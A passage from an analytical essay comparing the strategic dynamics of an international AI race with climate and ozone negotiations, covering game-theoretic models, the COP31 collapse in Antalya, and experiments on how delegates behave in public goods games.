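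This argument is good on conquest but less reassuring about economic dominance, which may be enough to make a government race. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly expects its rival to win everything will act as though *q* were high, and might even attack the rival's laboratories first.

### One delegate for humanity

If A's delegate, unlike B's, cared equally about the people of both countries and could choose A's policy, the delegate would choose restraint whatever B did. Restraint by A makes the two countries' total payoff 6 instead of 4 if B also shows restraint, and 4 instead of 2 if B races.

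If B races, this raises the total payoff from 2 to 4, but the delegate's own country, A, falls from 1 to 0 while B rises from 1 to 4. Few governments would let a delegate repeat that choice.

The delegate doesn't need to be fully impartial to choose restraint. Whatever B does, restraint lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises B's by 3, so a delegate who values the people of B more than a third as much as their own would restrain. If both delegates felt this way, each side would get 3 without any threats.

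With only one such delegate, unconditional restraint also gives B no reason to stop racing. B gets 4 a year by racing and would get only 3 by restraining, so it will keep racing. A more far-sighted delegate would make A's restraint conditional, racing for a round or two in the hope of bringing the total back up to 6. But B may not believe this threat, because B knows the delegate cares about the total, and carrying out the threat lowers the total from 4 to 2 for as long as it lasts. An ordinary nationalist's threat is credible, because racing against a racer is in A's interest, so it may do humanity more good.

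The sacrifice achieves even less if racing alone is dangerous for the racer. In the assurance game, a lone racer gets 2 and the other side gets 0, the same total as when both race. These totals leave out people in other countries. Counting them would strengthen the case for restraint if one racer endangers them less than two racers would, but it wouldn't make B more likely to reciprocate.

### What institutions add, and what realists say about it

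Monitoring is probably the most useful thing an institution can offer here. The analysis so far has assumed that cheating is always detected. Dasdan proves a more general result for the case where each round of cheating sets off a public alarm with some probability and there are no false alarms. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the weight states must place on the future for restraint to hold in the original dilemma rises from one third to one half. If they catch only a tenth, it rises to about 0.83.

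Cooperation depends on how quickly rivals react to cheating, as well as on whether they can detect it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. In much of the model, a longer delay before a rival reacts makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead in that time.

AI is difficult to inspect. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so entangled that checking one would expose secrets about the other. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI systems recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware. Miles Brundage is more hopeful, and thinks verification is feasible for frontier systems, though not for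 the many smaller ones. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so inspectors could ask a country to account for most of its computing power and then worry about the rest.

Institutions can also link issues. Suppose A and B also have a trade agreement worth 2 a year to each, which ends if either cheats on AI. Mutual restraint is now worth 5 a year, a year of cheating is worth 6, and every year afterwards is worth 1, so the threshold falls from one third to one fifth. Reputation works similarly. If a government breaks its word on AI, others may be reluctant to sign agreements with it on fishing or extradition.

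Realists reply that inspectors see only what states let them see. They argue that cutting off trade also hurts the country that does it, and that rivals who expect such threats will try to depend on each other less. They also argue that a bad reputation matters little to a government that thinks its survival is at stake. Mearsheimer argues more generally that institutions mostly reflect the interests of the powerful states that set them up, and so have little effect of their own.

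The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the great powers' battleships, gives Leicht some support. By his account in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, good arguments failed to stop the naval race for years after the First World War. The treaty came when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships.

But institutionalists never claimed that agreements work against their signatories' interests. Keohane argues that institutions are hard to build, so governments have a reason to keep existing ones even after the circumstances that produced them change. The naval limits, which covered battleships that were large and easy to count, lasted until Japan withdrew in the mid-1930s. Realists seem right that institutions rarely make states want to cooperate. When states already want to, the calculations above suggest that good monitoring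 could determine whether they manage it. The threats are also harder to organise among many states than between two, and economists who study climate treaties often find that only small groups are stable.

### What kind of game is the AI race?

Recent papers disagree, mostly because they assume different things about the danger. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems, treats races over capabilities as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. They argue that anyone who thinks that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

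Abraham and colleagues give a test for telling the two games apart. Suppose racing alone raises a country's chance of getting to AGI first from 50 to 75 percent, and arriving first is worth 8 points more than arriving second. Racing then gains the country 2 points on average. If the harm that risky AGI would do to each country is less than 2 points, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is greater, mutual caution becomes stable and they face a coordination problem. The model makes the large assumption that both governments see the same risks and rewards.

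Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on expert surveys. Their formulas can be used to estimate roughly what two evenly matched states would do in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Above that, each state would pause even if the other raced. When one state is well ahead, it may pause for safety while the other races to overtake it.

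A country that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to cause extinction would presumably put the harm far above 8.9, while one that expects a damaging but manageable accident might put it below 1.6. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that accumulating shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar result when the players can change speed at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a steady pace, and whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable pattern. If it is moderate, keeping pace with safety research is also stable, and if it is high, racing flat out is no longer stable. Fudenberg and Koh model firms, but think the results might also apply to the United States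 and China. They assume that the firms ignore harm to everybody else, and note that considering it would make restraint easier. This is one practical reason to want negotiators who care about outsiders, even if restraint doesn't strictly require it.

Dasdan takes the gloomiest view. The paper, which Dasdan revised in November 2026, compares AI with long working hours, climate change and other coordination failures. It lists five conditions for what Dasdan calls a structural tragedy:

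- several actors decide independently;
- each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage at others' expense;
- seeking the advantage pays whatever the others do;
- everyone would still prefer universal restraint to a universal race;
- enforcement is difficult.

The third and fourth conditions guarantee that everyone races in a single round, and a computer has checked the proof. Dasdan scores AI as a harder case than climate change or nuclear weapons, but the scores are Dasdan's own judgement, and the argument that AI meets the conditions is informal. Dasdan hasn't measured how patient governments are or how likely they are to detect cheating, and leaves open whether the race is a dilemma or an assurance problem. The claim that racing would persist over many rounds is a hypothesis, and a verified voluntary pause of at least a year by the major developers would count against it.

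In Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman uses the word "tragedy" for a different problem. He argues that interest in regulating AI is weakest among those with the most leverage over it and strongest among those with the least. He gives three causes. Companies now hold much of the power that public bodies once had, and they produced all but three of the dozens of significant AI models released in 2022. Most states fear that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere. And global institutions handle collective problems badly, as they have with climate change.

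Reis adds that governments often prefer to rely on powerful companies, because a successful technology firm can make its home country more powerful abroad. This fits realism well. But Chesterman's problem would remain even if every government could be trusted to keep its word, because the countries that could impose limits on AI may not want to, and a small country that wants strict limits has no powerful AI companies to restrain.

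The companies' position has shifted since Chesterman wrote. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that other American AI leaders soon agreed. Chesterman suspected that companies ask for regulation partly to raise their competitors' costs, and critics have said much the same of the 2026 proposal. Even so, the companies' new position gives Washington one less reason to refuse, at least if Beijing can be persuaded to slow down too.

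Chesterman has proposed an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would share the technology's benefits with countries that promise not to turn it into a weapon. He sees a serious flaw in the comparison, because governments negotiated the nuclear agency while the world was still feeling the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Chatham House, a London think tank, also expects that lasting rules on AI may come only in response to a crisis. A crisis might change the interests of the countries with the most leverage, but they could still take a long time to agree. Armies first used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915, and governments didn't sign a comprehensive ban until 1993.

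## What have the climate talks shown?

Almost every government has taken part in the United Nations climate talks since the early 1990s. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it comes from, so everyone benefits when a state cuts its emissions, but that state pays for the cuts. The talks are therefore a long record of what delegates with national instructions achieve when free-riding is easy.

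### Barrett's model

In the 1990s the economist Scott Barrett worked out why a climate treaty might stay small. The simplest version of his model has N identical states. Each can cut its emissions at a cost of *c*, and each cut gives a benefit of *b* to every state, including the one that makes it. Suppose there are ten states, *b* is 1 and *c* is 2.5. A state acting alone would pay 2.5 to get 1, so no state acts alone. But if all ten cut, each pays 2.5 and gets 10, for a net gain of 7.5.

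Nobody can force a state to sign a treaty or stay in it. Barrett therefore looks for a self-enforcing treaty, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The members do whatever is best for them as a group. If one member's cut brings each member a benefit of *b*, it is worth *k* times *b* to a group of *k* members. They all cut if that is at least *c*, the cost of a cut to the member making it.

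| Members | Do they cut? | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | Yes | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10 | Yes | 7.5 | (no outsiders) |

A treaty with three members is stable because if one left, the other two would stop cutting emissions, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0. A treaty with four members is not stable because a state that left would still benefit from the other three's cuts, and its payoff would rise from 1.5 to 3. The stable treaty has the smallest number of members, *k*, for which *k* times *b* is at least *c*, which is three here.

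The answer is three whether the world has 10 states or 190. The treaty achieves 30 percent of what full cooperation would with 10 states, but less than 2 percent with 190.

The threat to race forever if either side cheats could keep two AI powers to an agreement. Members of a large climate treaty could likewise threaten to stop cutting emissions if any state left. Barrett doubts that this threat would be credible, because in a treaty of ten states, the nine that stopped cutting to punish the one that left would each give up a gain of 6.5.

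A higher cost makes the stable treaty bigger but much less useful. If *c* is 9.5 in the ten-state world, all ten states must join before cutting is worthwhile, and each then gains only 0.5. Barrett concluded that treaties of this kind attract many members only when there is little to gain from cooperating.

Real states differ enormously in size, and their governments care about more than these two numbers, so there is no reason to expect exactly three signatures on a climate treaty. The useful prediction is that a treaty can have wide membership or deep cuts but is unlikely to have both.

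### Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set binding targets for rich countries to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels, on average, by 2008–12. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets, since rich countries had caused most of the problem and could better afford to go first.

The US Senate had already rejected that arrangement. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate agreement that bound rich countries without binding developing ones over the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's government signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate. In Putnam's terms, what the Senate would ratify did not overlap with what developing countries would accept, and the American delegates signed a deal they had no prospect of getting ratified.

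Canada did ratify, but its emissions rose well above its target and it withdrew in 2011. The countries that remained met their targets as a group, helped by the collapse of Soviet-era industry after 1990. Meanwhile, emissions grew quickly in countries without targets.

At Copenhagen in 2009, governments tried to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the main terms of a short accord among themselves, but several smaller countries objected and the conference only "took note" of it. Pardikar (2026) recalls in *Counterpoint* that the talks ended without a formal agreement because rich and developing countries were so divided. In the accord, rich countries promised developing countries $100 billion a year by 2020, but they first passed that sum in 2022, according to the UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), an early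 version of a declaration for the 2026 talks.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated national targets with pledges that each government writes for itself, called nationally determined contributions. Governments submit new pledges every five years and must report on their progress, but there is no penalty for missing a target. Near the end of the conference, the American delegation found "shall" where it had expected "should" in a sentence about rich countries' targets. That wording might have required Senate approval of the agreement, so the organisers corrected it as a drafting error.

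Nearly every state joined. The United States left in 2020, came back in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and hardly any other country followed it out. This is roughly what Barrett's model would lead one to expect, because the agreement asks governments mainly for things they have already decided to do. (The International Court of Justice has since read it as more demanding than that.)

### How much warming have governments avoided?

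Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges with what the Paris goals require, which is to keep warming "well below" 2°C and try for 1.5°C. In October 2026, UNEP projected about 2.6°C of warming this century if governments carry out their pledges in full, and 2.8°C under existing policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

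UNEP now considers warming above 1.5°C unavoidable. The best remaining path would bring temperatures back down by the end of the century, but global emissions would have to fall 45 percent between 2025 and 2035. The pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 percent, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The 2°C limit looks more reachable. *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), UNEP's text as reposted by the environmental blog Desdemona Despair, puts the 2035 shortfall at 6 billion tonnes a year for staying below 2°C and 16 billion for the 1.5°C path. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025.

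Projected warming was considerably higher before the Paris Agreement, though estimates vary. The draft declaration for the 2026 talks cites projections of more than 4°C, while UNEP's 2025 report starts from 3 to 3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. The fairest comparison is probably between the policies in force then and those in force now. On that basis, Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable* reports that expected warming has fallen by about 1°C since 2015.

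One degree is a large difference, and it is evidence against calling the climate talks a plain failure. But the latest projections are no better than those of a year earlier. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming if countries fully met their pledges, which is lower than the 2026 figure, and 2.8°C under current policies, the same as in 2026.

Global emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016, but it is hard to say how much of this slowdown is due to the talks. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, though it also reports that solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Germany and China did a great deal to make solar panels cheap, and both had industrial reasons to do it.

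In Barrett's model, cheaper clean energy lowers the cost *c*. A modest fall doesn't help, since at a cost of 1.9 the stable treaty shrinks from three members to two. But once the cost drops below 1, every state cuts emissions in its own interest and no treaty is necessary. Some of the progress since Paris probably happened this way, with governments building solar farms because they are cheaper than coal plants.

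### The collapse in Antalya

The 31st annual conference, COP31, met in Antalya in November 2026 under the joint presidency of Turkey and Australia. The presidency wanted a "cover decision", an overarching political declaration in addition to the technical agenda items, and proposed calling it the Antalya Pact.

The main dispute was over fossil fuels. In Dubai in 2023, states had agreed to contribute to a transition away from them. Many governments wanted to repeat that commitment and add a roadmap for carrying it out. The same demand had nearly caused the previous conference, in Brazil, to collapse. Perry World House's *Reflections from COP30* cites press reports that more than 80 countries supported it there.

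Russia and a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia refused any mention of fossil fuels in the pact, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). They also refused to attach the word "clean" to a target for using more electricity. In *The COP We Need #7*, Goodfellow (2026) reports that Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who ran the negotiations, later recalled the Saudi position on the fossil fuel wording as "these words must be out".

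The presidency left those words out of the final draft. According to *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026), the draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal, aimed to raise electricity's share of final energy use to 35 percent by 2035, and called for carbon capture on the scale of a billion tonnes. The prominence of carbon capture looked suspicious without those words, because it can let power stations and factories keep burning fossil fuels.

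The EU, the UK, Norway, Panama, Belize, the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu refused this draft. Ghana, speaking for the African countries, and India, speaking for a bloc called the Like-Minded Developing Countries, would have accepted it, although they thought its funding provisions were weak. The conference closed on 22 November, two days late, without a pact.

Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), an analysis published the next day, faults the pact for lacking clear references to either curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Many developing countries were also angry that the conference had left a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation undecided.

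The campaign group Third World Network puts most of the blame on the EU. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, write that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition. Citing unnamed sources, they say the EU pressured a developing country in a "threatening tone" and claimed that 130 countries supported the roadmap. By their count, blocs that together include more than 100 developing countries did not support it. They also say rich countries resisted developing countries' requests for money throughout the talks.

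The EU says it was defending science and the Paris Agreement. In The Brussels Times' *EU rejects COP31 decision, citing failure to address science and fossil fuels* (2026), the climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, called the outcome a step backwards, and the Irish minister Darragh O'Brien said the EU could not endorse a text that "did not respond to the science". The European Commission also pointed to the EU's €32.3 billion of public climate finance in 2025, more than any other contributor gave.

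These accounts mostly agree about what happened. The exporters vetoed the words on fossil fuels, and then the EU and others vetoed a text without them. The EU has the better case on substance, since it was asking for something every state had accepted three years earlier. The head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, replied that the draft recalled the Dubai agreement in its entirety. Third World Network's complaint about money is harder to dismiss. Wording on fossil fuels costs European governments little beyond what they had already decided to spend, whereas more finance would come out of their budgets.

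The collapse was less complete than many headlines suggested. States adopted mostly limited or procedural decisions on a mechanism to help workers and communities through the energy transition, support for countries hit by climate disasters, adaptation, and technology. They did not agree on the programme for cutting emissions faster or on guidance for future national pledges. Around 80 countries signed a separate pledge on the electricity target.

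### Would a vote have helped?

The climate talks run on consensus because states could not agree on a voting rule at the start. They have applied draft rules of procedure without a voting rule ever since. Papua New Guinea and Mexico have long proposed amending the convention to let states vote as a last resort. The conference put their proposal on hold on the first day in Antalya, as Goodfellow (2026) notes in *The COP we need*.

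Chatterjee and Kung report that states also failed to reach consensus on a separate agenda item about whether to keep making decisions by consensus. Under the draft rules, the item therefore passes automatically to the next conference, in Addis Ababa.

Panama had asked for decisions by simple majority, and Vanuatu's climate minister wanted to stop a small group of states from blocking everyone else. But they might not have liked the result of majority voting. Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) counts at least 32 countries that rejected the pact, which left out fossil fuels. If nearly everyone else would have accepted it, a majority would have adopted it over the objections of Panama and Vanuatu.

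European Parliament Research says that more than 130 parties refused the text. If so, a majority could have restored the words. But that number is hard to reconcile with the African countries and India's bloc being ready to accept the text. The presidency might also have written a different draft if it had needed only a majority, so nobody can be sure what voting would have produced.

For now, the EU plans to push for reform of the summits while working through smaller coalitions, according to Euronews' *EU pushes to overhaul UN climate summits after COP31 collapse* (2026). Barrett's model suggests that such coalitions can hold together, but outsiders will free-ride on them. The coalitions could still do a lot of good if their spending makes clean technology cheap enough for outsiders to buy.

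### Island states

Most delegates in Antalya could at least imagine a gap between their country's interests and the world's. For a delegate from the Marshall Islands, where most of the land is within a couple of metres of sea level, the gap is small, because the country can protect itself only if the whole world cuts emissions quickly.

Small island states have used this position well. They got the 1.5°C goal into the Paris Agreement when larger countries preferred 2°C. Vanuatu led the campaign for the 2025 court opinion on climate change. In the closing session in Antalya, Vanuatu's delegation said that consensus "must never come at the expense of our people's survival" (Goodfellow, 2026, *The COP We Need #6*).

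Nobody outside these countries appointed their delegates or can dismiss them. But these delegates act for humanity's good more than most delegates do, and they can do so while fully obeying their instructions. A delegate doesn't need Barder's internationalism, or any unusual virtue, if the country's interests already match humanity's.

The match isn't perfect. Island states emit well under 1 percent of global greenhouse gases, so a rapid end to coal would hurt them very little, but it could take away an Indian mining town's livelihood. An impartial representative would have to consider that loss. Island states also want money from richer countries, as the Marshall Islands' delegate Kathy Jetnil-Kijiner made clear when she complained that partners had come with "empty hands". They don't always agree with each other either. According to Chatterjee and Kung, some did not support the fossil fuel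 roadmap.

The bigger problem for island states is their weak bargaining position. In the model, a state's influence comes from having emissions to cut, and island states have almost none. Their moral authority has helped set goals for everyone, but it has done much less to make large emitters meet them.

### Why the ozone treaty did better

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Every UN member has joined it, and governments have phased out about 99 percent of the substances it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. The delegates who negotiated the treaty served their national interests, just as climate delegates do.

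The most important difference is that large countries gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol's limits would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it well over $1 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer, even if it acted alone. In Barrett's terms, *b* was far larger than *c*, at least for rich countries with light-skinned populations.

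The cost was low partly because only a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont alone made about a quarter. Once it saw that it could sell substitutes, it supported international limits, which would bind its competitors too.

Some countries still had little reason of their own to join, so the protocol bans its members from trading in the controlled chemicals with outsiders. To see the effect of such a ban in the ten-state model, suppose each outsider loses 0.4 in trade for every member of the treaty, while members lose nothing. With three members, a fourth state would get 1.5 by joining and 1.8 by staying out, so it stays out. With four members, a fifth would get 2.5 by joining and 2.4 by staying out, so it joins. Each new member then makes joining more attractive to the remaining states, until all ten are in.

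Trade bans can therefore turn a small treaty into a universal one, provided enough states join at the start. They are much harder to use against climate change. CFCs went into a limited range of products, but fossil fuels go into nearly everything, so a ban on trade with countries that pollute would be ruinous for the countries that imposed it. The EU has tried a milder charge on the carbon in certain imports, and developing countries complained about it in Antalya.

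The ozone treaty's other inducement was money. In 1990 its members set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and China and India joined the treaty soon afterwards. The fund has needed only a few billion dollars over more than three decades. The equivalent for climate change is at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and rich countries met their first target, $100 billion a year, two years late.

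Members can also vote to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. This requires a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both rich and developing countries, and the result binds everyone. In practice they have reached consensus, but a lone objector gains much less by holding out when the others can go ahead without it.

### Is AI more like the climate or the ozone layer?

AI is like ozone in that a few countries matter most. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the companies building frontier AI, whereas the ten largest emitters of greenhouse gases produce only about two-thirds of the total. Two governments can watch each other and retaliate in ways that 190 can't, so Barrett's pessimism about large treaties applies less to AI. It would apply more if the most dangerous systems became cheap enough for dozens of countries to build.

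AI has only two key countries, but they are rivals. If Germany cuts its emissions and China doesn't, Germany loses some money but doesn't fall into China's power. Governments that fear falling into a rival's power if they lag in AI have a reason to race that has little to do with free-riding, and compensation will not easily remove it.

Climate negotiators have also had time to fail and try again. Eighteen years passed between Kyoto and Paris, and the first serious attempt to replace Kyoto failed about twelve years in. Governments could then build on what they had learned, although the delay added a great deal of carbon dioxide to the air. Frontier AI changes within months, so pledges that governments renew every five years would be too slow. The ozone negotiators are a better model, since they tightened their first treaty repeatedly as the science and the substitute chemicals improved.

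Verification is easier for the climate than for AI. Analysts can estimate most of a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns. But UNEP's totals leave out military emissions for lack of reliable data. Studies put military emissions at about 5.5 percent of the world total, according to Health Policy Watch. Armed forces would probably seek the same exemption for AI, where it would matter far more. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they can't tell from outside what its computers are doing.

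Good information hasn't been enough to protect the climate, though. Anyone can look up how far the pledges fall short, but little happens to the governments responsible. Monitoring can reassure states that want restraint, but it does little when a government prefers to leave the effort to others.

Whether governments want restraint depends largely on who would be harmed. Climate change does much of its damage in poor countries and to people not yet born, while the largest emitters have been comparatively safe. Smaller AI harms may follow the same pattern, with American or Chinese models causing power cuts and bank failures in countries that can't afford good defences. An uncontrolled superintelligence would also endanger the country that built it, so a government convinced of that danger would have a selfish reason to hold back, as the United States had with CFCs.

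Technology may not help with AI as solar power helped with climate change. Cheaper clean energy makes it easier to stop burning coal, but as AI becomes more capable, a country that holds back gives up more. The nearest equivalent to a cheap solar panel would be a safety method that developers could use while giving up almost nothing.

AI also has no obvious equivalent of the Marshall Islands. A country without AI companies may be badly exposed to the risks, but it usually also wants cheap access to the best models. Its delegate may therefore oppose a limit that would make everyone safer.

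## How do people behave when they negotiate for a group?

In the models of the AI race and the climate talks, a delegate adds up a country's gains and losses. Real delegates may be kinder or more suspicious than that, and they may behave differently when other people depend on them. Psychologists and economists have studied this mostly by having students play games for small sums of money.

It is well established that groups compete harder than individuals. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) pooled 130 comparisons of play between individuals with play between groups, in games where both sides had reasons to cooperate and to compete. The groups were generally more competitive, which Wildschut and colleagues attributed to greater fear and greed. The difference was larger when the conflict of interest was severe and when group members had to reach a joint decision.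 It was smaller against an opponent who reciprocated, as in tit for tat, than against one who simply cooperated.

A delegation normally speaks through one person, though, and that person might be more reasonable than a committee.

### Choosing a representative in a climate game

*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 630 students from five German universities. In the basic game, six players each receive €40 and can pay some of it into a climate account over ten rounds. If the account reaches €120, everyone keeps the money they did not pay in. If it falls short, each player has a 90 percent chance of losing that money. €20 from each player would be enough, but every player would rather give less and let the others make up the difference.

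In another version, 18 players formed six "countries" of three, and the target rose to €360 to account for the extra players. One member of each country decided how much all three would pay, while the other two watched. A computer picked the first representatives at random, so there is no reason to think they were greedier than anyone else. Yet they contributed significantly less than people playing for themselves. Of the 15 groups of representatives, 5 reached the target, compared with 9 of the 15 groups of six individuals.

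The students played three games, and after each of the first two, each country could keep its representative or elect another. The representatives kept after the first game had contributed less than those voted out. After the second game this difference was no longer statistically significant, but players who had promised to give less than their fair share were over-represented among those elected, and they generally kept their promises. Countries re-elected a representative who had given less than a fair share in 42 cases, and in 34 of them the representative again gave less.

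Voters tended to choose candidates like themselves. Players who made selfish promises voted for selfish candidates 71 percent of the time, and players who made fair promises voted for fair candidates 79 percent of the time. Each country had three members, so its position depended a good deal on which kind of player was in the majority.

Selfish representatives did well because the others paid more to make up the shortfall. Suppose two of the six pay in €36 each instead of the fair share of €60. The other four then have to pay €72 each to reach €360, which leaves each of their countries with €48 while the selfish countries keep €84. If the four pay only €60 each, the group misses the target, and each of their countries has a one-in-ten chance of keeping its remaining €60, which is worth €6 on average. Paying the extra €12 is therefore sensible, even though it is unfair. In the experiment,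 fair representatives made up the whole shortfall in 4 of the 15 groups in the first game and in 10 of them by the third.

Milinski and colleagues call this extortion, and argue that it helps to prevent disaster, because a selfish player who gets others to give more is better than a selfish player who doesn't. That is a low standard, and over the three games the groups of representatives still contributed a smaller share of what was needed than the groups of six individuals. In the later games, the groups of representatives did somewhat better than groups of 18 people deciding for themselves. That difference could be chance, or perhaps six people can coordinate more easily than 18.

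Extortion may also lead to worse outcomes in AI negotiations than in climate negotiations. One country can offset another's pollution by cutting its own emissions further. But if another country pushes ahead with its most dangerous AI work, the first can't offset that risk by holding back more of its own.

### Listening to the least generous teammate

Delegates can feel this kind of pressure even if they never face another election. *Delegation and public pressure in a threshold public goods game* (İriş, Lee and Tavoni, 2019) describes an experiment at a Korean university in which 224 students played a similar game. In the versions with delegates, 12 students formed four teams of three, and each team elected one member to play all six rounds. Each team had 120 laboratory dollars a round, and the four teams together had to contribute 240 to be safe. Teammates shared the winnings equally, so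 a delegate had the same financial interest as the other two and should have played like someone playing alone.

Delegates who decided in a separate room gave slightly less than individuals playing for themselves, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another version, the teammates sat behind their delegate and each sent a note suggesting how much to give. The four teams' total contribution was about 51 laboratory dollars lower than when individuals played for themselves, a difference of about a fifth of the target. The notes were not binding, and the teammates could not see the delegate's decision until the end of the session.

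The teammates' suggestions were about as generous as those in the other version, where the delegates never saw their teammates' suggestions. But the delegates tended to follow the lower of the two suggestions, and the higher one had no significant effect. At least one teammate suggested giving nothing in 93 of 192 decisions, and the delegate gave nothing in 63 of those.

İriş and colleagues suggest that delegates were afraid of letting their teammates down. If a delegate gives generously and the group still misses the target, the delegate has wasted the team's money, possibly against one teammate's explicit advice. The experiment introduced the notes and the teammates' presence together, so it can't show which mattered more.

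This is a one-sided version of the mandate view, since the delegates mostly did what the less willing teammate wanted. Something similar could happen when several ministries have to approve a delegate's instructions, if the ministry that wants to concede least gets its way.

The risk of a loss affected contributions more than the pressure did. When the chance of a loss after missing the target rose from 55 to 95 percent, a group's contributions rose by about 101 laboratory dollars. Contributions fell when the players did not know which of two targets applied. Governments considering limits on AI face both kinds of uncertainty.

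### One leader for everyone

Delegation has worked very well in some experiments. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon (2011) put 216 people, mostly students in Pittsburgh, into groups of nine. Each player received 100 tokens a round and could keep them or put them into a common account. Each token in the account paid 0.15 to every player, so it earned the group 1.35 but returned 0.15 to the giver. Each player ended the round with 135 tokens if everyone gave everything, compared with 100 if nobody gave anything.

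When players decided for themselves and could not talk, they contributed around 45 percent of their tokens at first, but only about 1 percent by the twentieth round. In groups that elected one member each round to set everyone's contribution, contributions stayed above 85 percent on average.

The leader could make the other eight members pay while contributing nothing. Leaders did this in about 7 percent of rounds, and only 30 percent of those who did won the next election, compared with 93 percent of leaders who made everyone contribute in full. Groups also tended to choose well at the start because they could see how much each member had given in earlier rounds. Ten of the 16 groups first elected their most generous member.

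Majorities could still abuse the arrangement. One leader proposed that five members contribute nothing and the other four contribute all their tokens, explaining, "I would always be leader because the vote is 5–4". Under that plan, each member of the majority gets 160 tokens and each member of the minority gets 60, less than the 100 they would have had if nobody contributed. Such plans made up about 3 percent of decisions, but the leaders who carried them out won the next election 60 percent of the time.

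The Pittsburgh game differs from the German and Korean games mainly in whom the representative answers to. In Pittsburgh, everyone affected by the decision could vote for or against the leader. In the German and Korean games, each representative answered to two teammates, and nobody else in the group had any say over the representative.

In Kocher, Tan and Yu's experiment, *Providing Global Public Goods* (2018), nine players formed three teams, and each team elected a delegate who set contributions for its own members. The delegates didn't exploit their teammates, although theory suggested they would. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Delegation in the provision of global public goods* (2014), they set the same contribution for everyone on their team. But delegates cooperated only if the other delegates did, and because some teams gave less than others, total contributions fell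 over time and the group as a whole did worse than it could have.

These experiments don't show that accountability alone makes the difference, because the Pittsburgh leader could also force everyone to contribute, which no one can do to 193 states. In a second experiment by Hamman and colleagues, each player chose whether to come under the leader's authority, and those who stayed out could free-ride on the rest. Groups that could not talk beforehand contributed 11 percent of their tokens. Groups that could chat online for up to 90 seconds before each round contributed 60 percent on average, and three of the six kept up full contributions in most rounds.

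This is mildly encouraging, since diplomacy consists mostly of talking. But a player who handed over control risked about 50 cents a round, while a state that gives up its veto could be risking its security.

### How far do small games carry over?

Real negotiations are unlikely to produce the same percentages as these experiments, in which the teams were equal in size and wealth and each delegate only had to choose a number. İriş and colleagues think cooperation was probably easier in their game than in real negotiations, which involve more countries and greater inequality between them. But real delegates also have options that these players lacked, such as offering compensation, linking one issue to another, or spending a year on a text.

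In the German game, two voters watched every decision. Few citizens follow AI negotiations that closely, so pressure on a delegate is likely to come from the ministries and companies that do.

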